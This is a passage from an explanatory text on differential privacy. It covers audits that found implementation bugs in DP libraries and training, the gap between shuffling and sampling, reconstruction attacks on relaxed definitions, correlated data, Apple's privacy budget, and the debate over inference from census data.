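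- The last publishes only whether the number of 1s in a secret column is odd or even. Someone who knows every other entry can work out the missing one, but the auditor knows none of the coin flips and can only guess.

As in the last example, the main obstacle for DP-SGD is that each update mixes the effects of many canaries. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) also studies when a single run is enough, treating each coin flip as a bit sent over a noisy channel. An audit with many runs can in principle get arbitrarily close to the true ε of any program, but only with the right pair of datasets and the right attack.

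### A bug that made the noise 4,096 times too small

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited backpropagation clipping, a published training method. The method's open-source code produced a classifier that identified 98.9% of handwritten digits correctly, with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10⁻⁵, and outperformed earlier private methods by a factor of 30.

"Debugging Differential Privacy" (2022) audited a training algorithm that was claimed to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.21. The audit used one image of a digit, with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern added in the corner. It trained 100,000 models on the standard 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one. The attack classified a model as having trained on the altered image if the model's loss on that image was below 2.64. It flagged 4,922 of the models that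 had trained on the image and 174 of those that had not. These counts put ε above 2.79, over 13 times the claimed value, with more than 99.99999999% confidence. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence.

The cause was a mistake about averaging, which the clinic's numbers illustrate. DP-SGD should clip each patient's gradient to length 1 before averaging over a batch of 100, so that no patient can move the average by more than 0.01. Suppose the program averages first. Dividing by 100 reduces Anna's gradient from length 17.7 to 0.177, which is below the limit of 1, so clipping doesn't change it. If the program still adds noise of about 0.01, based on the intended limit, her effect on the average is nearly 18 times as large as the noise.

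The audited system used batches of 4,096 images, so its noise was 4,096 times too small for the guarantee. The true ε could therefore have been far above 2.79. Its developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other systems with very similar mistakes. They suggest a simple check that the original code failed, which is to confirm that a batch's gradient is never longer than the batch size times the most that one record is supposed to contribute.

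### Twelve libraries

An attack on a finished model can show that something is wrong but not where. The February 2026 audit by Cebere and colleagues examines the program itself. It runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, replacing the output of each noisy step with the recorded one. Everything outside those steps should be identical in both runs, and any difference means that confidential data has leaked without added noise. The audit also compares the inputs to each noisy step in the two runs. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the program is adding too little noise.

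Eight of the 12 libraries had at least one flaw. These are some of them:

| Library | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values, then calculates from the original data | One outlier can change the result by any amount |
| Diffprivlib | Calculates sensitivity from the lower end of a range only | For ages 0 to 100, a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000 |
| Synthcity | Uses a noise formula that can reach zero | Some settings release the exact value |
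| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy steps but counts only one | The real ε can be twice the reported one |
| dpmm | Takes each column's range from the data | One extreme record changes the range |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of records in training | Leaks information about the size of small datasets |

The flaws differ greatly in seriousness, so the total of 13 is a poor guide to how many people they exposed. One, in SmartNoise SQL, only made the reported privacy loss too high. But Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug they found in each program, so there may be more. Most of the libraries they tested with infinite or undefined values also mishandled them, and only Google's handled them correctly throughout.

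The researchers found no flaws in the parts of OpenDP, PipelineDP, JAX-Privacy and Google's library that they tested, though they stress that this doesn't prove the code correct. They gave maintainers 60 days to release patches and planned to describe the fixes later, but the February paper lists none. Cebere had reported a similar problem in Opacus in 2022, and it was still unpatched.

The original research code for JAM, a method for making synthetic data, correctly used a sensitivity of 4. When the method was moved into a larger package, the code there wrongly assumed a smaller value. Neither a proof nor an audit of the original code would have revealed the error.

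### Noise with gaps in it

The privacy proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that the noise can take any real value. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so they can produce only some of these values. Cebere and colleagues list such floating-point errors among the known ways to break a privacy guarantee, citing Mironov (2012).

Suppose a crude noise generator can produce only multiples of 0.3. If the true number of cancer diagnoses is 83, the published count can take values such as 83.0, 83.3 and 83.6. If it is 82, the nearby possible values are 83.2, 83.5 and 83.8. Anyone who sees 83.3 knows that the true count is not 82, however wide the noise is. Real computers leave much smaller gaps between possible values, but the gaps are uneven, and an attacker who sees every digit may still rule out some candidates for the true count.

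Whole-number noise, like that in the 2020 census system, closes these gaps for counts, because every whole-number result can come from a true count of either 82 or 83. But a whole-number counter that stores its value in eight bits may jump from 127 to −128 when one more person is added. That person changes the count by 255, while the noise is designed to hide a change of 1.

### Shuffling the data and calculating ε for sampling

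The proof for DP-SGD assumes that each batch is an independent random sample, so a record might be in no batch, one batch or several. Most large training systems shuffle the records and cut them into equal batches because this is faster, which puts every record in exactly one batch per pass. The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD described shuffling as the practical method but calculated ε for independent sampling because the analysis was easier. Many developers also shuffle the records but calculate ε as if they had sampled independently.

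*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed how wrong the reported ε can be, using the case of one pass over the data in 10,000 steps with δ set to one in a million.

| Noise (σ) | ε with independent sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

Under the guarantee reported in the first row, one person's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by about seven, but the real factor is nearly 60,000.

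Shuffling, like sampling, is meant to hide which steps used Anna's record, but batches of equal size can reveal which batch contains it. Suppose her record adds 1 to a batch's total and every other record subtracts 1. In batches of 100, the total before noise is −98 for her batch and −100 for every other batch. With little noise, an attacker can often identify her batch, and shuffling then adds almost no privacy. At σ = 0.5, the lower bound on ε for shuffled data is almost equal to 10.997, the ε for data in a fixed, known order.

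This calculation uses a simplified version of DP-SGD and records designed to be as revealing as possible. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, therefore audited shuffled training itself, including settings used for leading private models. Their lower bounds on ε were up to four times the value that the usual calculation gives. For one image classifier with a calculated ε of 1.0, the audit showed that the true ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, the lower bound was only 0.96, which is consistent with the calculation. The violations often appeared only with small batches and an attacker who could tamper with the training.

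Some programs take shortcuts when shuffling, either shuffling only part of the data at a time or forming the batches first and then shuffling their order. When the calculated ε was 0.1, the audits found that the actual ε was at least 0.29 with the first shortcut and at least 1.00 with the second. Annamalai and colleagues found these shortcuts in 2.6% of public code repositories for non-private training, so a developer who adds privacy to existing code could inherit them.

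Developers can avoid the problem by sampling as the proof requires. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for large datasets by spreading the work over many machines. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale systems still shuffle the data instead.

### Noise that depends on the actual data

Some researchers have tried to get more accurate results by weakening the definition of differential privacy. One variant, individual differential privacy, applies the guarantee only between the dataset the curator holds and its neighbours. Its supporters argue that there is no need to hide differences between datasets that nobody has. A group of economists and statisticians who wanted the Census Bureau to stop using differential privacy mentioned such mechanisms as a possible alternative.

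Under this variant, the curator can set the noise by how much changing one row of the *actual data* could alter the answer. Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* that this can reveal the entire dataset. Suppose the health department's survey contains 83 cancer diagnoses, and an attacker asks whether the count exceeds a certain number, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each answer uses an ε of one ten-billionth, so the noise is around ten billion if changing one row could alter the answer, and zero otherwise.

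| Question | Could changing one row alter the answer? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| More than 81? | No | 1 |
| More than 82? | Yes | −3,718,204,551.2 |
| More than 83? | Yes | 12,064,930,877.4 |
| More than 84? | No | 0 |

The huge numbers are useless as answers, but the noise reveals that the count is within one person of the threshold. Only a true count of 83 produces this pattern. A single noisy reply to "more than 82?" shows that the count is 82 or 83, whereas a truthful "yes" would show only that it is at least 83. Ordinary differential privacy would add the same enormous amount of noise to all four answers, because for each question there is some dataset in which changing one row changes the answer.

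Protivash and colleagues used such questions to recover every field of a bank's 45,211 customer records. The attack took 5.4 million questions, with a total ε of about 0.0005 by the variant's own rules. It would have taken 5.2 million if the system had returned true answers without any protection. Finding out whether a particular person was in the data took two questions.

The attack works even if the curator always adds some noise. If the curator doubles the noise when one row could affect the answer, the attacker can divide the same tiny ε among 1,000 repetitions of a question and measure how widely the replies vary. This identified the amount of noise correctly in all two million simulations. A version of the definition that protects groups of k people also fails for any dataset of at least 2k people.

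The ε in this variant looks credible because it obeys the usual rules for composition and post-processing, but the variant lacks the chain from neighbour to neighbour that group privacy relies on. It compares only pairs that include the actual dataset, so the chain breaks after one step. Protivash and colleagues prove that this type of definition allows the curator to leak whatever information about the data determined the choice of mechanism. If that choice may not depend on the data, the variant reduces to differential privacy.

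Some relaxations avoid this weakness. Adding a small δ, for example, keeps the group protection that rules out reconstruction. A system can also adapt its noise to the data safely, but only if the amount of noise itself reveals little.

### Who has to be trusted

The bugs, the rounding and the shuffling were failures of engineering, not of the definition. Backpropagation clipping leaked because its noise didn't satisfy the definition, and Tramèr and colleagues used the theorem that supports the guarantee to prove that something was wrong. A precise claim is easier to refute than a promise that data are "anonymised", and it can also be easier to repair. Aircloak answered each attack on Diffix by blocking a particular kind of question, whereas correcting the noise restores a limit on all attacks, though it can't help people whose data an earlier release has already exposed.

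The reply doesn't apply to individual differential privacy, where the software satisfied its definition but the definition was flawed. That definition differs from differential privacy despite the similar name, so a reader has to check which datasets count as neighbours before interpreting ε.

Differential privacy removes the need to predict what attackers will know or try, but even when the definition is sound, the protection depends on the code, the random numbers and the calculation of ε. Cebere and colleagues recommend established frameworks such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which track sensitivity automatically, over code written for one project. A careful user would also check how the program formed its batches and whether outsiders have audited the version that ran. Surprisingly good accuracy at a very small ε is a reason to check the implementation more closely, as it was for backpropagation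 clipping.

Outsiders can do little to check a privacy claim when a company releases only a model and a value of ε. They can't control which canaries enter the training data, and attacks on the finished model alone give weak lower bounds on the true ε. Without the code, or a report from an auditor who had access to the training, they have to trust the company.

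## What can still be learned when the guarantee holds

An attacker may still learn Anna's secrets even if the software is correct and the reported ε is accurate. Differential privacy limits only how much her own data can affect the releases the curator counted, and that limit depends on what the curator treated as "her data". Her secrets may appear in other people's records, in data the guarantee didn't cover, or in a pattern that holds for everyone like her.

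### A phone number in fifty messages

A guarantee for each passage of text, like VaultGemma's, gives little protection to a secret that many passages contain. Suppose a messaging company trains a model on its customers' messages with ε = 0.5, and Anna's home phone number appears in 50 of them, 30 written by Anna and 20 by her partner. How well the guarantee protects her number depends on whether the company's unit of privacy was a message, a user or a household.

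By the group rule, the total ε for the ten-digit number is 0.5 multiplied by how many units contain it. The table shows the resulting limit on an attacker who knows none of the digits, if δ is zero. The last column shows the loss of accuracy for each type of unit, measured as the standard deviation of the Laplace noise the company would need to add when publishing a count of messages on some topic at ε = 0.5, if no user sent more than 30 messages and no household more than 50.

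| Unit of privacy | Units containing the number | Total ε | Best chance of guessing the number | Noise on a count of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 50 | 25 | 88% | 3 |
| User | 2 | 1 | 1 in 3.7 billion | 85 |
| Household | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 6 billion | 141 |

A guarantee with a positive δ weakens even faster, because δ can grow to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k units. With 50 messages at ε = 0.5, a δ of one in ten billion grows to more than 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

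The company can cut the noise to 14 and still protect users by counting at most five messages from each person. The count then underrepresents people who write a lot.

Protecting each user still doesn't cover what other people write about Anna. If 50 neighbours each mention her illness in a message, the total ε for that fact is again 25. Even a fact that 50 people discuss can be private, since they may have discussed it in a group that her employer could not read.

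### Relatives and a contagious disease

Other people's records can reveal Anna's secrets even if they don't mention her. Kifer and Machanavajjhala based their 2011 "no free lunch" argument on this. Any release accurate enough to show whether an outbreak reached a town will reveal Anna's health to an attacker who knows that she is ill if it did and well if it didn't. This is true even if the noise hides the effect of each individual record. To publish something useful and also prevent such inferences, a curator has to assume something about how people's data are related.

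Suppose ten relatives live at one address, and an infectious disease has infected either all of them or none, with equal probability. The health department publishes the number of cases there with Laplace noise at ε = 1. An attacker who guesses "everyone" when the figure is above 5, and "no one" otherwise, is right 99.7% of the time, although the accuracy limit for a single person's data at this ε is 73%. The limit for a group of ten applies here, and its total ε of 10 allows an accuracy of up to 99.995%.

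If Anna is one of the ten and refuses to take part, the true count is either 0 or 9. The attacker moves the threshold to 4.5 and is still right about her 99.4% of the time. Her record would have raised that accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

This is the main reply to the argument, and *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) makes it precise. In the paper's example, Ada and her son Byron take part in a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect both her own answer and Byron's, so changing her genes could multiply the probability of a result by up to e^(2ε). Changing only her answer could multiply it by at most e^ε, however closely the two answers are related. Differential privacy therefore limits the *effect* of each person's answer on the result. It also limits what the result reveals about that answer if people's data are independent, or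 if the attacker already knows everyone else's data.

Researchers have disagreed about whether this is a flaw in the definition. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal used people's social ties on Gowalla, a location-sharing network, to infer their locations from differentially private results. They wrote that differential privacy implicitly assumes records are independent. Frank McSherry, one of the definition's inventors, replied in the comments that it makes no such assumption. He said it protects data that comes *from* a person but may not protect data *about* them. Mittal answered that removing his genome from a database might not keep it secret if a close relative's genome was in the database. McSherry agreed, but questioned whether anyone has the right to suppress a relative's contribution for that reason.

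McSherry is right about what the theorem promises. Liu confirmed in the comments that, by their measure, an attacker who knows how records are related gains information even at ε = 0, where the release can't depend on the data. That gain must come from what the attacker already knew. Still, a household's infection is a fact about particular people, unlike the general link between smoking and cancer, and a curator can't defend revealing it as the purpose of research.

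A curator who knows which records belong together can protect them as a group. To give the ten relatives a combined ε of 0.1, the department would need noise of about 141 cases, and the attacker would be right only 52% of the time. But that much noise would make figures for small areas useless. Liu and colleagues instead propose adding noise according to how strongly the records depend on each other. Their method assumes that the curator knows exactly how strong this dependence is, although overestimating it is safe. For genomes, it is also unclear where a family ends, since distant cousins share some DNA.

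### Members who resemble one another

Membership attacks can exceed the usual limit when the people in the training data have something in common. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) measures an attack's advantage as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. At ε = 1, the 73% limit on accuracy amounts to an advantage of about 46 percentage points. The paper proves that no attack can exceed this limit if members and non-members are drawn independently from the same population.

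The proof compares a training set that contains Anna with one that contains somebody else in her place, and it assumes the other records are equally likely in both cases. Suppose instead that a model was trained on patients from one of several hospitals, and the attacker doesn't know which. The other records probably come from Anna's hospital if she is a member, and from a different one if she isn't. The attacker is then comparing two entirely different datasets, and the only general limit is the one for groups, which multiplies ε by the number of people. For 1,000 patients, even ε = 0.01 per person gives a total of 10.

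Humphries and colleagues tested this with standard attacks that made no deliberate use of the similarities:

- When they split US census records into two dissimilar clusters and trained on one, the attacks came close to a perfect advantage at ε = 1 and above.
- When they trained on heart patients from one of four hospitals and used the others' patients as non-members, the attack did much better than when they mixed the patients.
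- When the members and non-members came from two versions of the same census data that different researchers had prepared, private training hardly reduced the leakage.

The increase was smaller for a Texas health region, and the researchers stress that none of this shows a flaw in differential privacy.

Their experiment with men's and women's records shows that the attacks were detecting differences between the two groups more than membership itself. A model trained only on women's records at ε = 0.01 appeared about as vulnerable as one trained without differential privacy on equal numbers of men and women. But when the training data were mostly men's, the attack's advantage could fall below zero. The model predicted incomes better for the mixed group of non-members than for the men it had trained on, so an attack that takes accurate predictions as a sign of membership tended to pick non-members.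 The models were also about as accurate on new people with the same mix of men and women as on the members, especially at low ε. The attack could therefore hardly have distinguished a woman in the training data from a similar woman who had refused to take part.

An attacker who works out which hospital supplied the data, and knows that it used all its patients' records, learns that Anna's was among them. Her record contributed almost nothing to this, and she could not have prevented it by withdrawing. The hospital could have made the inference less certain by training on a random half of its patients. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) likewise uses a definition of membership privacy that starts from a larger parent dataset, in which records may depend on each other.

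### A budget that renews every day

An organisation that collects data continuously can state a small ε for each item and still allow a very large total ε. In 2016 Apple announced that its devices would add noise to some usage data before sending them, so that even Apple could not see a user's true data. It did not publish ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by decompiling the software, tracing it as it ran and changing its settings.

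| Type of data | ε per item | Items allowed per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The allowance renewed every day, so it came to 480 over 30 days. Unused allowance carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days and then used them in ten languages could send ten reports in one day. The actual daily total was at most 6 on the Mac, where the links feature did not seem to work yet, and 14 on the iPhone software examined. In a test version of the next iPhone system, the allowance had risen by at least 29 per day. These measurements are from 2017 and are not evidence of Apple's current settings.

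Renewing the privacy budget daily protects each day of a person's data separately. That may be reasonable for a word someone types once, but it gives much weaker protection to a habit. If a phone reports the same yes-or-no fact by randomised response at ε = 1 every day, each report is true 73% of the time, but the majority of 31 reports is right more than 99% of the time. A phone can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and resending it while the fact stays the same.

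Apple said it attached no user or device identifiers to reports, which is the best defence of its system. An attacker who can't tell which reports come from the same phone can't average them, and the total for a month then overstates the risk. But users must trust Apple not to link the reports, and the system was supposed to protect them from Apple as well. The reports also contained labels with no added noise, which, according to Tang and colleagues, revealed which features a person used and in which language.

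A curator who publishes statistics faces a similar choice. If the town's clinic releases a monthly table at ε = 0.1, a long-term patient's total ε reaches 1.2 after a year and 12 after ten. The clinic can add more noise each month, publish less often, or state that its guarantee covers only one month.

### Public text in a private model

A developer can take a language model trained on web pages without differential privacy and fine-tune it with differential privacy on confidential records. The resulting ε covers only the confidential records. Suppose the town's clinic fine-tunes such a model on its patients' notes at ε = 1. Years earlier, Anna described her illness on a public forum, and several websites copied the post. The original model may have memorised the post, and the clinic's guarantee would still hold if the fine-tuned model repeated it word for word.

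In 2022 Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticised calling such models private. They argued that text on the public web can still be sensitive, because someone may have meant it for a particular audience or posted it without the consent of the person it describes. Defenders can reply that anyone could already have found the post with a search engine, which is a good answer while the page is still online. But if Anna deletes her post, the model keeps its copy. A model can also repeat her details to someone who wasn't looking for them.

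Their second objection is that researchers often test private fine-tuning on "private" datasets that closely resemble the public data, such as ordinary photographs or web text. The model may then have learned most of what it needs from the public data. A hospital with unusual scans might gain much less from that data, so it can't rely on the published accuracy at a given ε. The three researchers also pointed out that the most capable models may be too large for an organisation to run itself, so it would have to send its confidential records to another company. Differential privacy for the finished model would not protect the records from that company.

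Despite these objections, private fine-tuning still limits what the model reveals about the clinic's notes, which were never on the web. But the clinic should state that its ε applies only to the notes. Patients who have also written about their health online should not read ε as a limit on everything the model may reveal about them.

### Predicting a diagnosis from everyone else's data

Suppose the clinic's region trains a model on a million patients at ε = 0.1, and the model learns that a certain combination of age, prescriptions and symptoms indicates a particular disease nine times out of ten. An insurer enters Anna's details and concludes she probably has the disease. Her record could hardly have affected the model at this ε, so the insurer would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion without it.

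US researchers began arguing over a real case of this kind in 2021, shortly before the Census Bureau released the 2020 redistricting data. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) predicted voters' race from their surnames and addresses. The method combines the racial mix of a person's block with how common the surname is in each racial group. If 10% of a block is Hispanic and a surname is 20 times as common among Hispanic people as among others, a resident with that surname has a 69% chance of being Hispanic. If noise changes the block's share to 12%, the prediction rises only to 73%.

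One study predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina and checked the predictions against the voters' self-reported race, which is public. Predictions from the differentially private data were as accurate overall as those from the published 2010 census, although predictions for individual voters could differ considerably. An early draft of the study concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

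*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* replied directly to that draft. Its ten signatories argued that the prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, not a person's census answer. If someone moves across the country, their predicted ethnicity may change even though their actual ethnicity has not. On this view, the accurate predictions showed that the new system worked as intended, because it preserved the statistical pattern while protecting each respondent's answer.

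In *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) accepted that such predictions do not violate differential privacy and that some of the draft's language had been too strong. But they maintained that accurate predictions substantially raise the risk of disclosing the information the Census Bureau wanted to protect. They added that differential privacy is only one definition of privacy, and that the public may care more about the actual risk.

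Both sides are right, but about different questions. Differential privacy assures respondents that what an attacker can learn about them depends little on whether anyone used their data. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) uses the term "semantic privacy" for this assurance. Differential privacy does not assure respondents that people will be unable to guess their race. To provide that assurance, the Bureau would have to hide the racial mix of neighbourhoods, which courts and voting-rights lawyers need to know.

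Several reported attacks on differential privacy are inferences of this kind. Dwork and colleagues call them "the attack that isn't". OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists one from 2014 by Fredrikson and co-workers, along with a response by McSherry. Fredrikson and co-workers used a model for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to predict patients' genetic markers from their doses and other medical details. The same calculation can be used on a patient whose record the model's developers never had. The race predictions are also inferences of this kind. So are the location and hospital attacks, to the extent that they work equally well without the target's record, though they can reveal something much more specific than a general fact.

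To check whether an attack has broken the guarantee, a researcher can remove the target's record, run the mechanism again and repeat the attack. If the attack succeeds as often as before, it has not broken the guarantee. The attacks on faulty libraries and on individual differential privacy would succeed less often, because they depended on the target's own data.

An analysis can pass the check and still harm people. Anna may pay more for insurance because of what a million other patients' records revealed, even though her own record made no difference. No single patient can prevent this by refusing to take part, though all the patients with her disease could if they refused together. Differential privacy treats each person's decision separately, so it does not protect against a harm that depends on the whole group.

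Statistics can also harm people even when no one infers anything about an individual. Abowd and Schmutte recall that during the Second World War the Census Bureau gave the US Army data on small areas to help it intern Japanese Americans. If such a table had shown 500 Japanese American residents in a district, Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 would typically have changed the figure by about 14, and the Army could still have located the community. Hiding the whole community at a combined ε of 1 would have required noise of about 700, more than the number of people in it. An agency can prevent this use of its data only by not producing the table or by refusing to share it.
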